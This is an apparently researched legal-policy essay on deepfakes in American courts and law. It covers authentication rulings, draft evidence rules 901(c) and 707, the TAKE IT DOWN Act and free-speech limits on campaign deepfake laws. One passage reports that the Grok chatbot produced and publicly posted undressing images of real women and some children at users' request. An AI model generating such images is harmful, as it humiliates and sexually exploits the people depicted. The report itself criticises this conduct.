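Futurism's *Burden of Spoof* reports that *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, may be one of the first documented cases in which someone submitted a deepfake as real evidence. In March 2025 the self-represented plaintiffs asked the court to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Their exhibits included videos in which a woman, Geri Haas, appeared to testify. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) lists nine exhibits that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected AI had created or altered.

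Kolakowski compared two of the suspect videos with an exhibit that seemed to show the real Haas. The accents, gestures and facial expressions were very different. In the suspect videos, the speaker was monotone, her mouth movements did not match her words, and the picture looped. Another exhibit, a doorbell camera photograph, showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background.

The plaintiffs' explanation involved Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for iPhones. It failed because Apple had released those features only for much newer phones, as EDRM points out. Kolakowski found a fine too light and a referral for criminal prosecution too severe, according to PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference*. She dismissed the lawsuit on 9 September 2025 and refused to reconsider in early November, as reported in TechSpot's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due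 to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

Capra calls the Mendones video "one of the worst deepfakes ever". The judge caught it by eye, with the help of a better video of the same woman. The judge remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked "the time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. The threat of dismissal may deter some forgers, but only those who expect someone to detect the forgery.

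*Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts a federal case in Texas in which a confidential informant gave the government a fabricated recording that was convincing enough to help produce an indictment. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the case without giving a reason on the docket. The fabrication became public when a judge sentenced the informant in open court for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that the informant used AI, so the recording may have been a cheap fake. The case is still good evidence that prosecutors can bring charges based on a recording of something that never happened.

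### Opposite rulings in New York and Iowa

Courts disagree about how much proof a party needs when the other side merely raises the possibility of a deepfake. In February 2026 New York's highest court decided *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case involving videos that appeared to show an adult having sex with a child. The furniture and other details matched the real home. The judges held, by four votes to three, that nobody had properly authenticated the videos. The majority reasoned that matching details are weak proof because a forger can start with real pictures of a place. It also noted that someone who had had possession of the videos had technical skills.

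The dissenters objected that there was no evidence of forgery. Judge Madeline Singas asked what kind of expert a party would now need whenever an opponent "cries 'deepfake'". Judge Shirley Troutman asked how anyone could authenticate a video if matching details no longer counted.

On 9 October 2026 the Iowa Supreme Court sided with the dissenters in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes, her body and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court accepted her identification as enough. The defendant's lawyer had pointed to famous deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video.

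The New York majority was right that matching details prove less than they once did. But the victim in Iowa was asleep and did not have the original file, so it is hard to see what else she could have offered. Requiring expert proof in general would make such crimes harder to prosecute, while Iowa's approach could admit a convincing fake made by someone who knew the room. Canadian judges have reached a result closer to Iowa's. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that in *R. v. Medow*, a 2025 Ontario case, the court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had altered police body-camera footage.

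### How often deepfakes come up in court

The best figures come from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts. Brinsa reports that in January 2026 the Center surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialist courts. Of the 931 judges who replied (a 45% response rate), 15 (1.6%) said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. Most of the 15 had seen this happen only once.

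The survey counted claims that a recording was fake, so it would include false claims about genuine videos but miss forgeries that nobody challenged. It also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes and criminal cases, and which heard *Mendones*, *M.S.* and *Amyda*. No study has measured how often fabricated recordings reach American courts. Doing so would be hard because researchers would need to test a random sample of unchallenged exhibits. The 1.6% figure is good evidence that federal judges rarely hear such challenges, but it does not show that they rarely admit fakes.

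### Proposed Rule 901(c)

Since 2023 the advisory committee has been considering how to deal with deepfakes. Its current working draft of a new Rule 901(c) would raise the standard for authentication, but only after the challenger produced some evidence.

Under the version in Furman's May 2026 report, a party who says that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication". If the challenger does so, the judge could admit the item only if the party offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic. Challengers would normally have to give notice before trial, and the rule would also apply to items that Rule 902 lets in without a witness.

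| Situation | What the challenger must show | What the party offering the item must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 901 today | Nothing | Enough for a reasonable jury to find it genuine |
| Draft 901(c), bare claim of fakery | Has not shown enough | Same as today |
| Draft 901(c), claim backed by evidence | Enough for a reasonable person to find fabrication | That it is more likely than not genuine |

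*Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 federal case in Virginia, shows the difference the higher standard could make. The defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake, but the judge accepted the recording after hearing from a witness who knew the defendant's voice. According to the draft's explanatory note, such a witness would not ordinarily be enough once the challenger had met the first requirement. That seems sensible, because a good voice clone can fool people who know the speaker.

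It is less clear whether a sworn denial should be enough to trigger the higher standard. If it is, anyone willing to lie under oath can make the other side pay for an expert, but if it isn't, an honest person may have no way to challenge a fake that leaves no traces. In September, Capra proposed listing facts that could support a challenge, such as odd metadata, unexplained edits, a missing original file or gaps in the record of who had held it. The list, as Brinsa describes it, also includes independent evidence that contradicts the recording, but not a sworn denial.

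Most of these facts concern a file's history, and Brinsa points out that someone usually controls the records of that history. This could make the draft unfair to criminal defendants. In *United States v. Martinez*, the defendant said that wiretap recordings were fake and asked to inspect the original equipment. The court refused and left him to argue the point to the jury. Under the draft, he might need evidence from that equipment to get a hearing on fabrication. Judges could reduce the problem by allowing limited inspections, but the other side would then again have to spend money responding to a vague suspicion.

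The committee decided in May not to propose the change yet, because it had found few cases. Capra responds that a court can easily dismiss a baseless claim under the present rules, as the Iowa court did, but that those rules are too weak when the challenger has strong evidence of fakery. An exhibit can go to the jury even if the judge thinks it is probably fake. As a compromise, the committee is keeping a draft ready in case it is needed. This saves drafting time, but the draft would still need public comment and several stages of approval.

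On 15 October 2026 the committee heard from a panel of technical experts in Boston. Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported similar concerns from Meta. Even so, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI evidence project.

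### Proposed Rule 707 and the states

Rule 707 deals with a different problem, evidence that is openly presented as AI output. A technician might run a facial recognition program, for example, and testify to the match without knowing how the program works. If a human expert gave the same opinion, Rule 702 would require the party offering it to show that it rested on sufficient facts and reliable methods. A party can arguably avoid that requirement by offering the program's output without an expert. A deepfake detector's result could raise the same problem.

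The version published for comment in August 2025 applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert. The party using the output would have to prove it was reliable, and could no longer just authenticate it and leave the opponent to find its flaws. The committee had voted 8-1 to publish this version, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

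The comment period closed in February 2026, and the comments were mixed. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Many people objected to the word "machine". WLF (2026) pointed out that the word, taken literally, would cover a computer printout. Others feared that the rule would encourage AI evidence without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

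The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026. The new text refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines, requires notice to the other side, and requires an expert to explain the reliability of AI output unless the circumstances are exceptional. Capra says the hope is that parties will call an expert instead of using the rule. The committee did not send the redraft out for comment, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

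States can move faster because they write their own rules. In January 2025 the Utah Supreme Court Advisory Committee on the Rules of Evidence (2025) listed Rules 707 and 901 as in draft. Louisiana went further that year with Act 250, which requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to check that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This precaution takes little effort, but it would not have stopped the *Mendones* plaintiffs, who had no lawyer.

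## Sexual and reputational fakes: lawsuits and criminal penalties

Sexual fakes were hurting people years before the deepfake in *Mendones* reached an American court. Lawyers writing in 2019 disagreed about whether victims would do better by suing or by calling the police, though neither worked well at the time.

### What the fakes cost their victims

Nearly all the women Deeptrace identified in pornographic deepfakes in 2019 were famous, but from the beginning people also made fakes of women they knew. *Deep Fakes* quotes a Reddit user who wanted to make a pornographic video of an ex-girlfriend and had "lots of good photos" of her. A user of the chat service Discord had made a "pretty good" one of a girl from his high school, using about 380 photos from her Instagram and Facebook accounts. Such a video could pass between friends, or reach the victim's employer, without appearing on the sites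 Deeptrace searched.

Chesney and Citron expected victims to feel frightened and humiliated, whether or not the maker meant to hurt them, and to lose work. In a 2009 Microsoft study they cite, more than 90% of employers used search results to make decisions about applicants. An employer who finds a sex video doesn't have to believe it. Like the football teams that passed over Laremy Tunsil, the employer can choose someone else, and the applicant may never find out why. The prediction about work was an inference in 2019, since the study covered search results in general, not fakes.

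Deepfakes also make extortion easier, because a blackmailer no longer needs a real secret. The victim may pay because proof that the video is fake would come too late or reach too few people. Businesses face a similar risk. While a company is bidding for a government contract, for example, a rival could release a fake video of the company's chief executive bribing an official.

Some victims respond by saying less in public. In April 2018, a fake pornographic video with the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist and critic of the governing party, spread across the country. Ayyub later wrote that she had become much more cautious about what she posted. Private abuse can damage public debate by removing a participant, even if it doesn't change any viewer's mind about politics.

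Franks and Waldman (2019), in *Sex, Lies, and Videotape*, argue that such abuse drives women and minorities out of online life. They cite a 2016 survey in which one in ten women under thirty reported that someone had threatened to disclose intimate images of them. The survey predates deepfakes, so it measures threats that depended on having an intimate picture, whereas a deepfake can be made from an ordinary photograph.

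### Suing the person who made the fake

In *Pornographic Deepfakes*, Delfino (2019) invents a victim called Desdemona. Her boyfriend, Othello, takes many pictures of her on their trips, none of them sexual. After they break up, he uses an app to put her face on a performer's body in a pornographic video, then posts the video on social media with her contact information. The table shows how the seven legal claims that Chesney and Citron examined apply to her case.

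| Claim | What Desdemona must show | How it fares against Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | He copied a picture that she owns | Fails, because the photographer normally owns a photograph and he took them |
| Defamation | He carelessly or knowingly published a damaging falsehood about her | Strong if viewers think the video is real |
| False light | He recklessly gave the public a false and harmful impression of her | Similar to defamation, but some states, including Texas and Florida, don't recognise the claim |
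| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | His conduct was extreme and outrageous and caused her severe distress | Strong, even if viewers know the video is fake |
| Right of publicity | He used her likeness for commercial gain | Fails, because he made no money from it |
| Disclosure of private facts | He revealed true and private information about her | Fails, because her face is not private and the sex never happened |
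| Intrusion on seclusion | He invaded a private place or her private affairs | Fails, unless he broke into an account to get the pictures |

Small changes in the facts would change some of these answers. If Desdemona had taken the photographs herself, she could claim copyright and send the platform a takedown notice, though Othello might argue that his video was a fair use. If a website had charged people to watch the video, she would have a stronger publicity claim against the site. Courts often reject publicity claims when the material is newsworthy, but that exception would hardly help a site selling a private woman's likeness.

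A bigger difficulty is that many sexual deepfakes, including most in Deeptrace's count, are labeled as fake. A maker could argue that such a video says nothing false about the woman, which would defeat claims for both defamation and false light. A claim for emotional distress fits these cases better, because a video can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake.

A public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice with clear and convincing evidence. This standard should rarely protect the maker of a fake, who knows that it is false, but it does more for people who share a video without knowing where it came from. An actress suing over a labelled fake may also have to deal with *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), in which the Supreme Court held that a public figure cannot win damages for emotional distress over a parody unless it contains a false statement of fact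 made with actual malice. A court might well decide that a sex video is not a parody, but the actress would have to pay lawyers to argue the point.

Many victims, unlike Desdemona, do not know whom to sue, because the file may contain no clue to its maker, and software such as Tor can hide the poster's internet address. A maker who lives abroad may be out of reach even if identified. Chesney and Citron also warn that the publicity from a lawsuit can bring the video a new audience. Delfino writes that plaintiffs must sue in their own names, but courts sometimes allow a pseudonym.

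If a case costs $50,000 and the defendant owns only $20,000, a victim who wins still loses at least $30,000 unless someone else pays her lawyer. Winning also does not remove the copies that other people have posted, and Section 230 protects most of the platforms that host them. Chesney and Citron were right to call the prospects for civil suits mixed, because victims had two or three good claims but could use them mainly against known, solvent Americans.

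### What the police could do in 2019

Delfino preferred criminal law to lawsuits because a person with no money can still go to prison, and detectives can trace people whom a private citizen cannot. Chesney and Citron accepted both points but doubted that criminal law would help many victims, because local police often failed to pursue online stalking and lacked the training to investigate it. Federal prosecutors had a better record, but there were too few of them to handle more than the worst cases.

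The police in Delfino's story might be wrong, at least in California, when they tell Desdemona that Othello has broken no law. A state law that Delfino discusses makes it a crime to post someone's image or personal details online to make them fear for their safety and to provoke strangers into harassing them. The penalty is up to a year in jail. Posting Desdemona's contact information beside the video would be good evidence of that purpose. California and Texas also had laws against impersonating people online.

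Federal stalking law allowed up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 for using the internet to intimidate someone in a way that would cause substantial distress. However, it required a course of conduct, so a single upload might not be enough. All these laws depended on what the maker did besides publishing a sexual fake, such as threatening or repeatedly contacting the victim. If Othello had posted the video once, without her details, prosecutors would have had a much weaker case.

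By 2019 more than forty states had made it a crime to publish real intimate images without consent, often called revenge porn. Delfino explains that these laws rarely fit deepfakes because many required the victim to have expected the image to remain private, and a victim could not have had that expectation about an image that did not exist. Texas, for example, required a reasonable expectation that the material would stay private. The ENOUGH Act, a federal bill from 2017, had the same requirement and explicitly excluded simulated images.

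### Two proposals for a federal crime

Senator Ben Sasse of Nebraska introduced the first federal bill on deepfakes, the Malicious Deep Fake Prohibition Act, in December 2018. It would have punished anyone who made a deepfake intending its distribution to help bring about a crime or a tort (a wrong for which someone can sue), and anyone who knowingly distributed one with that intention. The maximum sentence was two years, or ten if the fake could facilitate violence or disrupt a government or an election. The bill had no cosponsors and expired within weeks.

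The bill was far too broad in some cases because it tied the crime to other wrongs. Delfino repeats an example by the law professor Orin Kerr, in which a woman makes a funny deepfake of herself as president and plans to give copies to her friends at a party with a band. If the band is loud enough to be a legal nuisance to the neighbours, holding the party is a tort, and she may have committed a federal crime under the bill.

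Delfino also thought Sasse's bill was too narrow, because it might not cover a sexual fake that broke no other law. That seems less of a problem if Chesney and Citron were right that publishing one normally amounts to the tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress. But prosecutors would still have had to prove that the maker intended the tort, and Delfino reasonably wanted to make the sexual fake itself the crime.

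Delfino's own draft, the Pornographic Deepfake Criminalization Act, would have applied to anyone who used the internet or another means of interstate commerce to make or distribute a pornographic deepfake. The prosecution would have had to prove three things:

- The video or image would look authentic to a reasonable observer.
- The defendant knew, or recklessly ignored, that a person in it had not consented and that distributing it could cause harm.
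- The defendant had no reasonable basis for thinking that the distribution touched on a matter of public concern.

Delfino treated both the person whose face appears and the performer whose body appears as victims. Making or distributing such a fake, or threatening to, carried up to five years in prison for a first offence and up to ten for a repeat offence or one involving a minor. Courts could also order the maker to pay the victims and a platform to remove the video.

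A federal law would apply in every state and bring in the FBI when the maker and the victim lived far apart. Section 230 does not block federal criminal charges, so a platform that recklessly distributed these videos could face prosecution. The draft is weakest where it covers making a fake that nobody else ever sees. The Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that a state cannot punish someone merely for possessing obscene material at home, so a ban on private creation would be harder to defend than a ban on publication.

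### The first state laws

Virginia made deepfakes a crime in the summer of 2019, although Delfino wrote late that year that no state had done so. From 1 July, Virginia's law against sharing nude images to coerce, harass or intimidate someone also covered falsely created images, with a penalty of up to a year in jail. This was the simplest solution available, since Virginia only had to add fakes to an existing law. The required motive left a gap, however, because a man who makes a sexual fake for fun and shares it with friends may not intend to harass anyone.

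California's Assembly Bill 602 began as a criminal bill, but legislators replaced the penalties with a right to sue, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2019. The actors' union supported it, while free speech and press groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union of California, criticised it. The law exempts material of legitimate public concern or political value, but a sexual fake does not count as newsworthy just because the person in it is famous.

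A disclaimer is also no defence under the California law, so the victim of a labelled fake no longer needs to show that anyone believed the video. Courts can award damages and lawyers' fees, which makes suing more affordable if the defendant can pay, but victims still have to find the maker. A separate California bill that would have made sexual deepfakes a crime did not get out of committee that year.

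### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress passed no federal criminal law of this kind for more than five years after Delfino's article. In 2022 it passed a law that lets victims sue over the publication of intimate images but does not mention altered or invented ones. Courts had not settled whether that law covers deepfakes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a legal analysis for members of Congress.

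President Trump signed the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) on 19 May 2025. Its criminal part, which took effect immediately, covers real intimate images as well as "digital forgeries", meaning fakes that a reasonable person could not distinguish from the real thing. To convict someone of publishing a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove all of the following:

- The defendant knowingly published it through an online service, without the person's consent.
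- The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting.
- What it shows is not a matter of public concern.
- The defendant intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

If a forgery depicts a minor, the prosecution must prove that the defendant intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually, but it does not have to prove lack of consent. The Act also criminalizes threats intended to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. It exempts police work, medical uses, legal proceedings and good-faith reports of abuse. A court must order anyone convicted of publishing an image to compensate the victim and give up any proceeds.

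Of the remedies that lawyers suggested in 2019 for sexual fakes, Delfino's proposal for a federal crime came closest to adoption. The Act is milder than that proposal in almost every respect, but it gives victims a much faster way to have an image removed.

| | Delfino's proposal | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake of an adult but not publishing it | Up to 5 years | Not covered |
| Publishing a fake of an adult | Up to 5 years | Up to 2 years |
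| Publishing a fake of a minor | Up to 10 years | Up to 3 years |
| Second offence involving an adult | Up to 10 years | Up to 2 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake of an adult | Up to 5 years | Up to 18 months |
| Threatening to publish a fake of a minor | Up to 10 years | Up to 30 months |
| How a victim gets it removed | Court order | Request to the platform, which has 48 hours |

Desdemona would probably have a good case under the Act because Othello published the video without her consent and it harmed her. The performer whose body he used would probably have no case, even if a tattoo made her recognisable, because she had exposed her body in a commercial film. The law therefore largely fails to protect the performer, whom Delfino counts as the second victim.

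Labelled fakes may also be a problem here. A court that considers the whole video, label included, might find that a realistic fake with the word "deepfake" across it is distinguishable from a real video. A court could also decide that only the realism of the face and body matters. The second reading fits the Act's purpose better, but criminal defendants normally get the benefit of a real ambiguity. Congress could have avoided the question by copying California's rule on disclaimers.

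The meaning of "publish" is similarly unclear. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act does not define the word, and that a court might decide it excludes sending an image to one person by private message. This could be a serious gap, because a single message to a victim's employer can do as much damage as a public post.

### The first conviction

James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026. Prosecutors believe he was the first person convicted under the Act, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Ohio. Between December 2024 and June 2025, Strahler sent harassing messages, including real and AI-made nude images, to at least six women. He made a video that appeared to show one woman having sex with her father and sent it to her co-workers.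 He also told women's mothers he would circulate explicit images of their daughters unless the mothers sent him nude photos of themselves.

Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and 100 web-based models on his phone. He used the faces of boys from his community in sexual videos and posted more than 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. A judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*.

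The new Act probably accounts for only a small part of that sentence. It allows at most three years for each publication offence, and Strahler also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The Act could not apply to the first five months of his harassment, which took place before it existed. Prosecutors could have sent him to prison without it. The case shows that they are willing to use the Act, but prosecuting someone like Othello, who posts one video and makes no threats, would be a better test of it.

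Strahler was also unusually easy to identify because he phoned his victims and left them voicemails. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that experts think such cases are becoming harder to prosecute. The 2019 worry about anonymous makers still applies, because police must identify a suspect before a court can impose a criminal penalty.

### Removal within 48 hours

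The second part of the Act lets people request the removal of intimate images published without their consent, even if no one has found the maker. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' posts have had to provide a way to make these requests, as have sites that publish such images as a regular part of their business. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are most sites that choose their own content, such as an online newspaper with a comment section.

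A victim, or someone acting for them, must send a signed request that identifies the image, gives contact details and states in good faith that the publication was not consensual. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A cropped or re-edited copy may need another request, so a determined harasser could keep the victim filing requests for a long time.

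It would be odd if the Act's removal part did not apply to deepfakes, but the wording leaves some doubt. The criminal part distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only intimate visual depictions. The Congressional Research Service notes that a platform could therefore argue that it has no duty to remove fakes. The better argument is that the removal part covers digital forgeries because the Act defines them as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

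The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, enforces this part of the Take It Down Act. In the week before the deadline, it sent reminders to companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* reports that at least 15 companies received them. It adds that the law probably also covers messaging and gaming services, though nobody knows how broadly the agency will read it.

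When the duty took effect, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no way to receive them. It also warned 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites to comply* (2026) reports that platforms can face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. In its letters, the FTC told the sites that its staff had "reason to believe" the duty applied to them and they had not complied.

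A removal duty is not well suited to nudify sites. If a site gives an image only to the customer who ordered it, the woman in the photograph may not know it exists, and the customer can post it somewhere else. In September 2026 the FTC was still asking victims, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), to report platforms that had missed the deadline. Letters and a complaint form are a start, but the useful measure will be how many valid requests platforms meet within 48 hours.

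### The objection about wrongful removal

The main objection to the removal duty is that platforms will delete lawful posts. A platform that wrongly keeps an image risks a $53,088 penalty, but it cannot be liable for removing, in good faith, a lawful image that appears unlawful. Even if keeping a disputed post has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to the full penalty, the expected cost is about $53. That is probably more than the post is worth to the platform, so deleting it without checking would be cheaper.

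Unlike copyright law, the Act gives the person who posted the image no right to challenge the decision. Copyright law allows a counter-notice, which can lead to the material going back up, and lets people recover damages from anyone who knowingly sends a false notice. Critics fear that politicians and other powerful people will use the new process against journalism or satire. Trump gave them an example in March 2025, when he told Congress that he would use the bill for himself because nobody was treated worse online.

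Supporters have some good replies. The Act applies only to intimate images of identifiable people, a small part of what people post, and anyone making a false request must sign it and give contact details. Delay also does more harm than in most copyright disputes, since people can copy a sexual image thousands of times while a platform considers both sides. Platforms were already free to remove almost anything, so users have not lost a legal right to keep their posts online.

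These replies justify fast removal better than they justify leaving out an appeal. A platform could take the image down within 48 hours and then let the poster argue that it was lawful. The Act does not forbid this, but it gives platforms no reason to spend money on it. Requiring an appeal and penalizing knowingly false removal requests would address much of the objection, and victims would lose little because the image would stay down during the dispute.

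The criminal part is probably more likely to survive a court challenge. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing real intimate images, and the federal offences share some of those laws' safeguards, such as the exception for matters of public concern. None of the state laws had a 48-hour removal duty, so the decisions upholding them provide less support for that requirement.

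### Grok and the bills that followed

In early January 2026, users of X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations. X then restricted how users could edit pictures of real people.

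The TAKE IT DOWN Act would have done only a limited amount about this. Its removal duty would not take effect for another four months, and the federal definition of an intimate image generally requires nudity or sexually explicit conduct. A fake of a woman in a bikini can humiliate her without meeting that definition. Grok also made sexual fakes easier to produce. Delfino had warned in 2019 that making one took no technical training, but FakeApp still needed hundreds of photographs. With Grok, anyone could make one by typing a request under a single picture of a stranger.

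Minnesota has since tried to regulate the tools with a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, condemns both the apps and Grok's pictures of people in bathing suits but calls the law "ridiculously overbroad". Regulating tools can prevent an image from being made, which is better than chasing copies of it. But ordinary image editors can often make the same images, so legislators have to decide how much a company must do to stop its customers from misusing a general product.

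The Grok scandal also revived interest in civil claims. On 13 January 2026 the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would clearly allow victims of sexual deepfakes to sue in federal court and would set damages at $150,000 in ordinary cases. The Senate had passed an earlier version in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The 2026 bill also needed House approval.

The NO FAKES Act is broader and focuses less on sexual abuse. It would give everyone a federal right to control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorised copies after being notified. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both houses in April 2025, and it went to committee. Unlike the right of publicity that Chesney and Citron examined, the new right would not depend on whether the maker earned any money, so it could help a private person as well as a famous singer.

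Set damages would help victims who cannot calculate their losses from a fake, and $150,000 might persuade a lawyer to take Desdemona's case if Othello has a house or a good salary. A woman who cannot find out who made the video would still have nobody to sue.

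## Free speech and the laws against deepfakes in campaigns

The TAKE IT DOWN Act exempts images of public concern, which should help it survive a free speech challenge. The same exemption would not work in a law against fakes of candidates, because almost anything a candidate appears to say or do is a matter of public concern. Even so, more than half of the American states have passed such a law. Federal judges have since blocked California's and Hawaii's laws, and have blocked Montana's law for the one group that sued.

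### Why Chesney and Citron opposed a ban

The Supreme Court gave false statements about public officials strong protection in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Supporters of Martin Luther King had bought a newspaper advertisement that misstated several details of how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner in charge of the police, sued for libel and won $500,000. The Court threw out the award and introduced the actual malice rule. It reasoned that if people could be ruined for an honest mistake, they would also avoid saying things that are true.

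That reasoning does little for a forger, who has made no honest mistake. *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) matters more for deepfakes because it concerned a deliberate lie. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, claimed to have won the Medal of Honor, though he had never served in the military. A federal law made that claim a crime. Six of the nine justices found the law unconstitutional, but they did not agree on why:

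- Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, would protect a lie like any other speech unless it causes a harm that the law has traditionally recognised, such as the loss of money in a fraud.
- Justice Breyer, writing for two, would give the government more room to punish false statements that people can check, as long as the law does not do disproportionate damage to free speech.
- Justice Alito, writing for the three dissenters, would have upheld the law. He would protect false statements of fact only where punishing them might also silence true ones.

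*Lies, Line Drawing, and (Deep) Fake News* (Blitz, 2018) explains that all nine justices in *Alvarez* were much more protective of falsehoods about politics, history and other matters of public concern than of other falsehoods. Chesney and Citron go a little further and find a consensus that laws against such falsehoods must pass strict scrutiny. Because no opinion in *Alvarez* had a majority, lawyers have pieced this rule together from the separate opinions; the Court did not announce it. But the judges who have struck down election deepfake laws have all applied strict scrutiny.

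Kennedy and Breyer also thought the government could restrict speech less by publishing a list of the people who had really won the medal. Anyone could then check a claim like Alvarez's. This works better for a medal than for a supposedly leaked recording, since nobody keeps a list of a politician's private conversations.

Chesney and Citron also had a practical objection to a ban. In *Deep Fakes* they worry even about a law that would require proof of intent to deceive and of serious harm. Intent is often unclear, so an official could prosecute a parody of an ally and ignore a parody of an opponent. People who feared this might avoid political satire even if no one was ever prosecuted.

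Chesney and Citron thought narrower laws against deepfakes could survive First Amendment challenges. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, defamation of private people, true threats, or speech that is part of a crime such as blackmail. Governments may also punish people who impersonate officials. Chesney and Citron cite the law professor Helen Norton, who argues that these impersonation laws cause little controversy because a lie about who is speaking harms the public as well as the person impersonated. They suggest that laws against impersonating candidates might survive for the same reason.

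Even so, they did not expect criminal law to protect elections very well. The most capable forgers would probably work for foreign intelligence services, and an American indictment would do little to deter someone who never plans to visit the United States.

### Blitz's comparison with forgery

Marc Blitz thought the government might have more power over deepfakes than *Alvarez* suggests. His argument starts from Justice Jackson's 1945 statement that every person must be "his own watchman for truth". That works well for opinions, since readers can judge an argument by thinking about it, but less well for distant events, which people know about only through reporters, scientists and recordings.

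A reader who doubts an online claim that a riot has broken out can wait for a news report or video footage. If the footage is forged too, the reader loses the means of checking the claim. Blitz therefore suggests that the government should have more power over a falsehood disguised as reliable evidence than over the same falsehood in words, and that in some cases it should not have to prove further harm. In his *Alvarez* opinion, Kennedy already accepted this for people who impersonate police officers, whom the state can punish even if nobody loses money.

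Blitz (2020), in *Deepfakes and Other Non-Testimonial Falsehoods*, develops the idea by imagining that the defendant in *Alvarez* had shown people a fake video of Ronald Reagan hanging the medal around his neck. When Alvarez merely claimed to have won it, his listeners knew they were relying on his word. The video would have let them think they were seeing the event for themselves, although he had invented what they saw. Blitz argues that free speech gives people control over their own statements, but not over the outside evidence that others use to check them.

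He admits that the line between evidence and statement is hard to draw. A man who falsely says he saw a riot and describes it in detail may be as convincing as a forged video, yet only the video would lose protection. A law against forgery would also have to exempt filmmakers who use the same technology to tell stories, as *Forrest Gump* did in 1994 when it showed President Johnson giving its hero a Medal of Honor.

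One of Blitz's examples makes the difficulty worse, because a rule against forged recordings would miss it. In September 2016 a website called the Christian Times Newspaper reported that someone had hidden tens of thousands of fraudulent ballots in an Ohio warehouse to help Hillary Clinton. A photograph with the story showed a man standing behind ballot boxes. The newspaper did not exist, and a recent graduate had invented the story to earn advertising money. The photograph was a real one from a British election, and only its caption was false, but it probably deceived readers as well as an altered picture would have.

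The comparison with forgery is still the best argument for treating some deepfakes differently from lies. It fits the fake Slovak recording of Michal Šimečka, which was presented as raw evidence of a private conversation, and the false RTÉ bulletin in Ireland, which also relied on a broadcaster's authority. It hardly fits Ken Paxton's ad about James Talarico and the Book of Genesis, since viewers could tell that one candidate was mocking another.

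### Franks and Waldman against the civil libertarians

Mary Anne Franks and Ari Waldman reject more of the traditional theory than Blitz does. They describe three "delusions" about free speech: that truth wins in an open marketplace of ideas, that the best answer to harmful speech is more speech, and that even modest restrictions end up silencing minorities.

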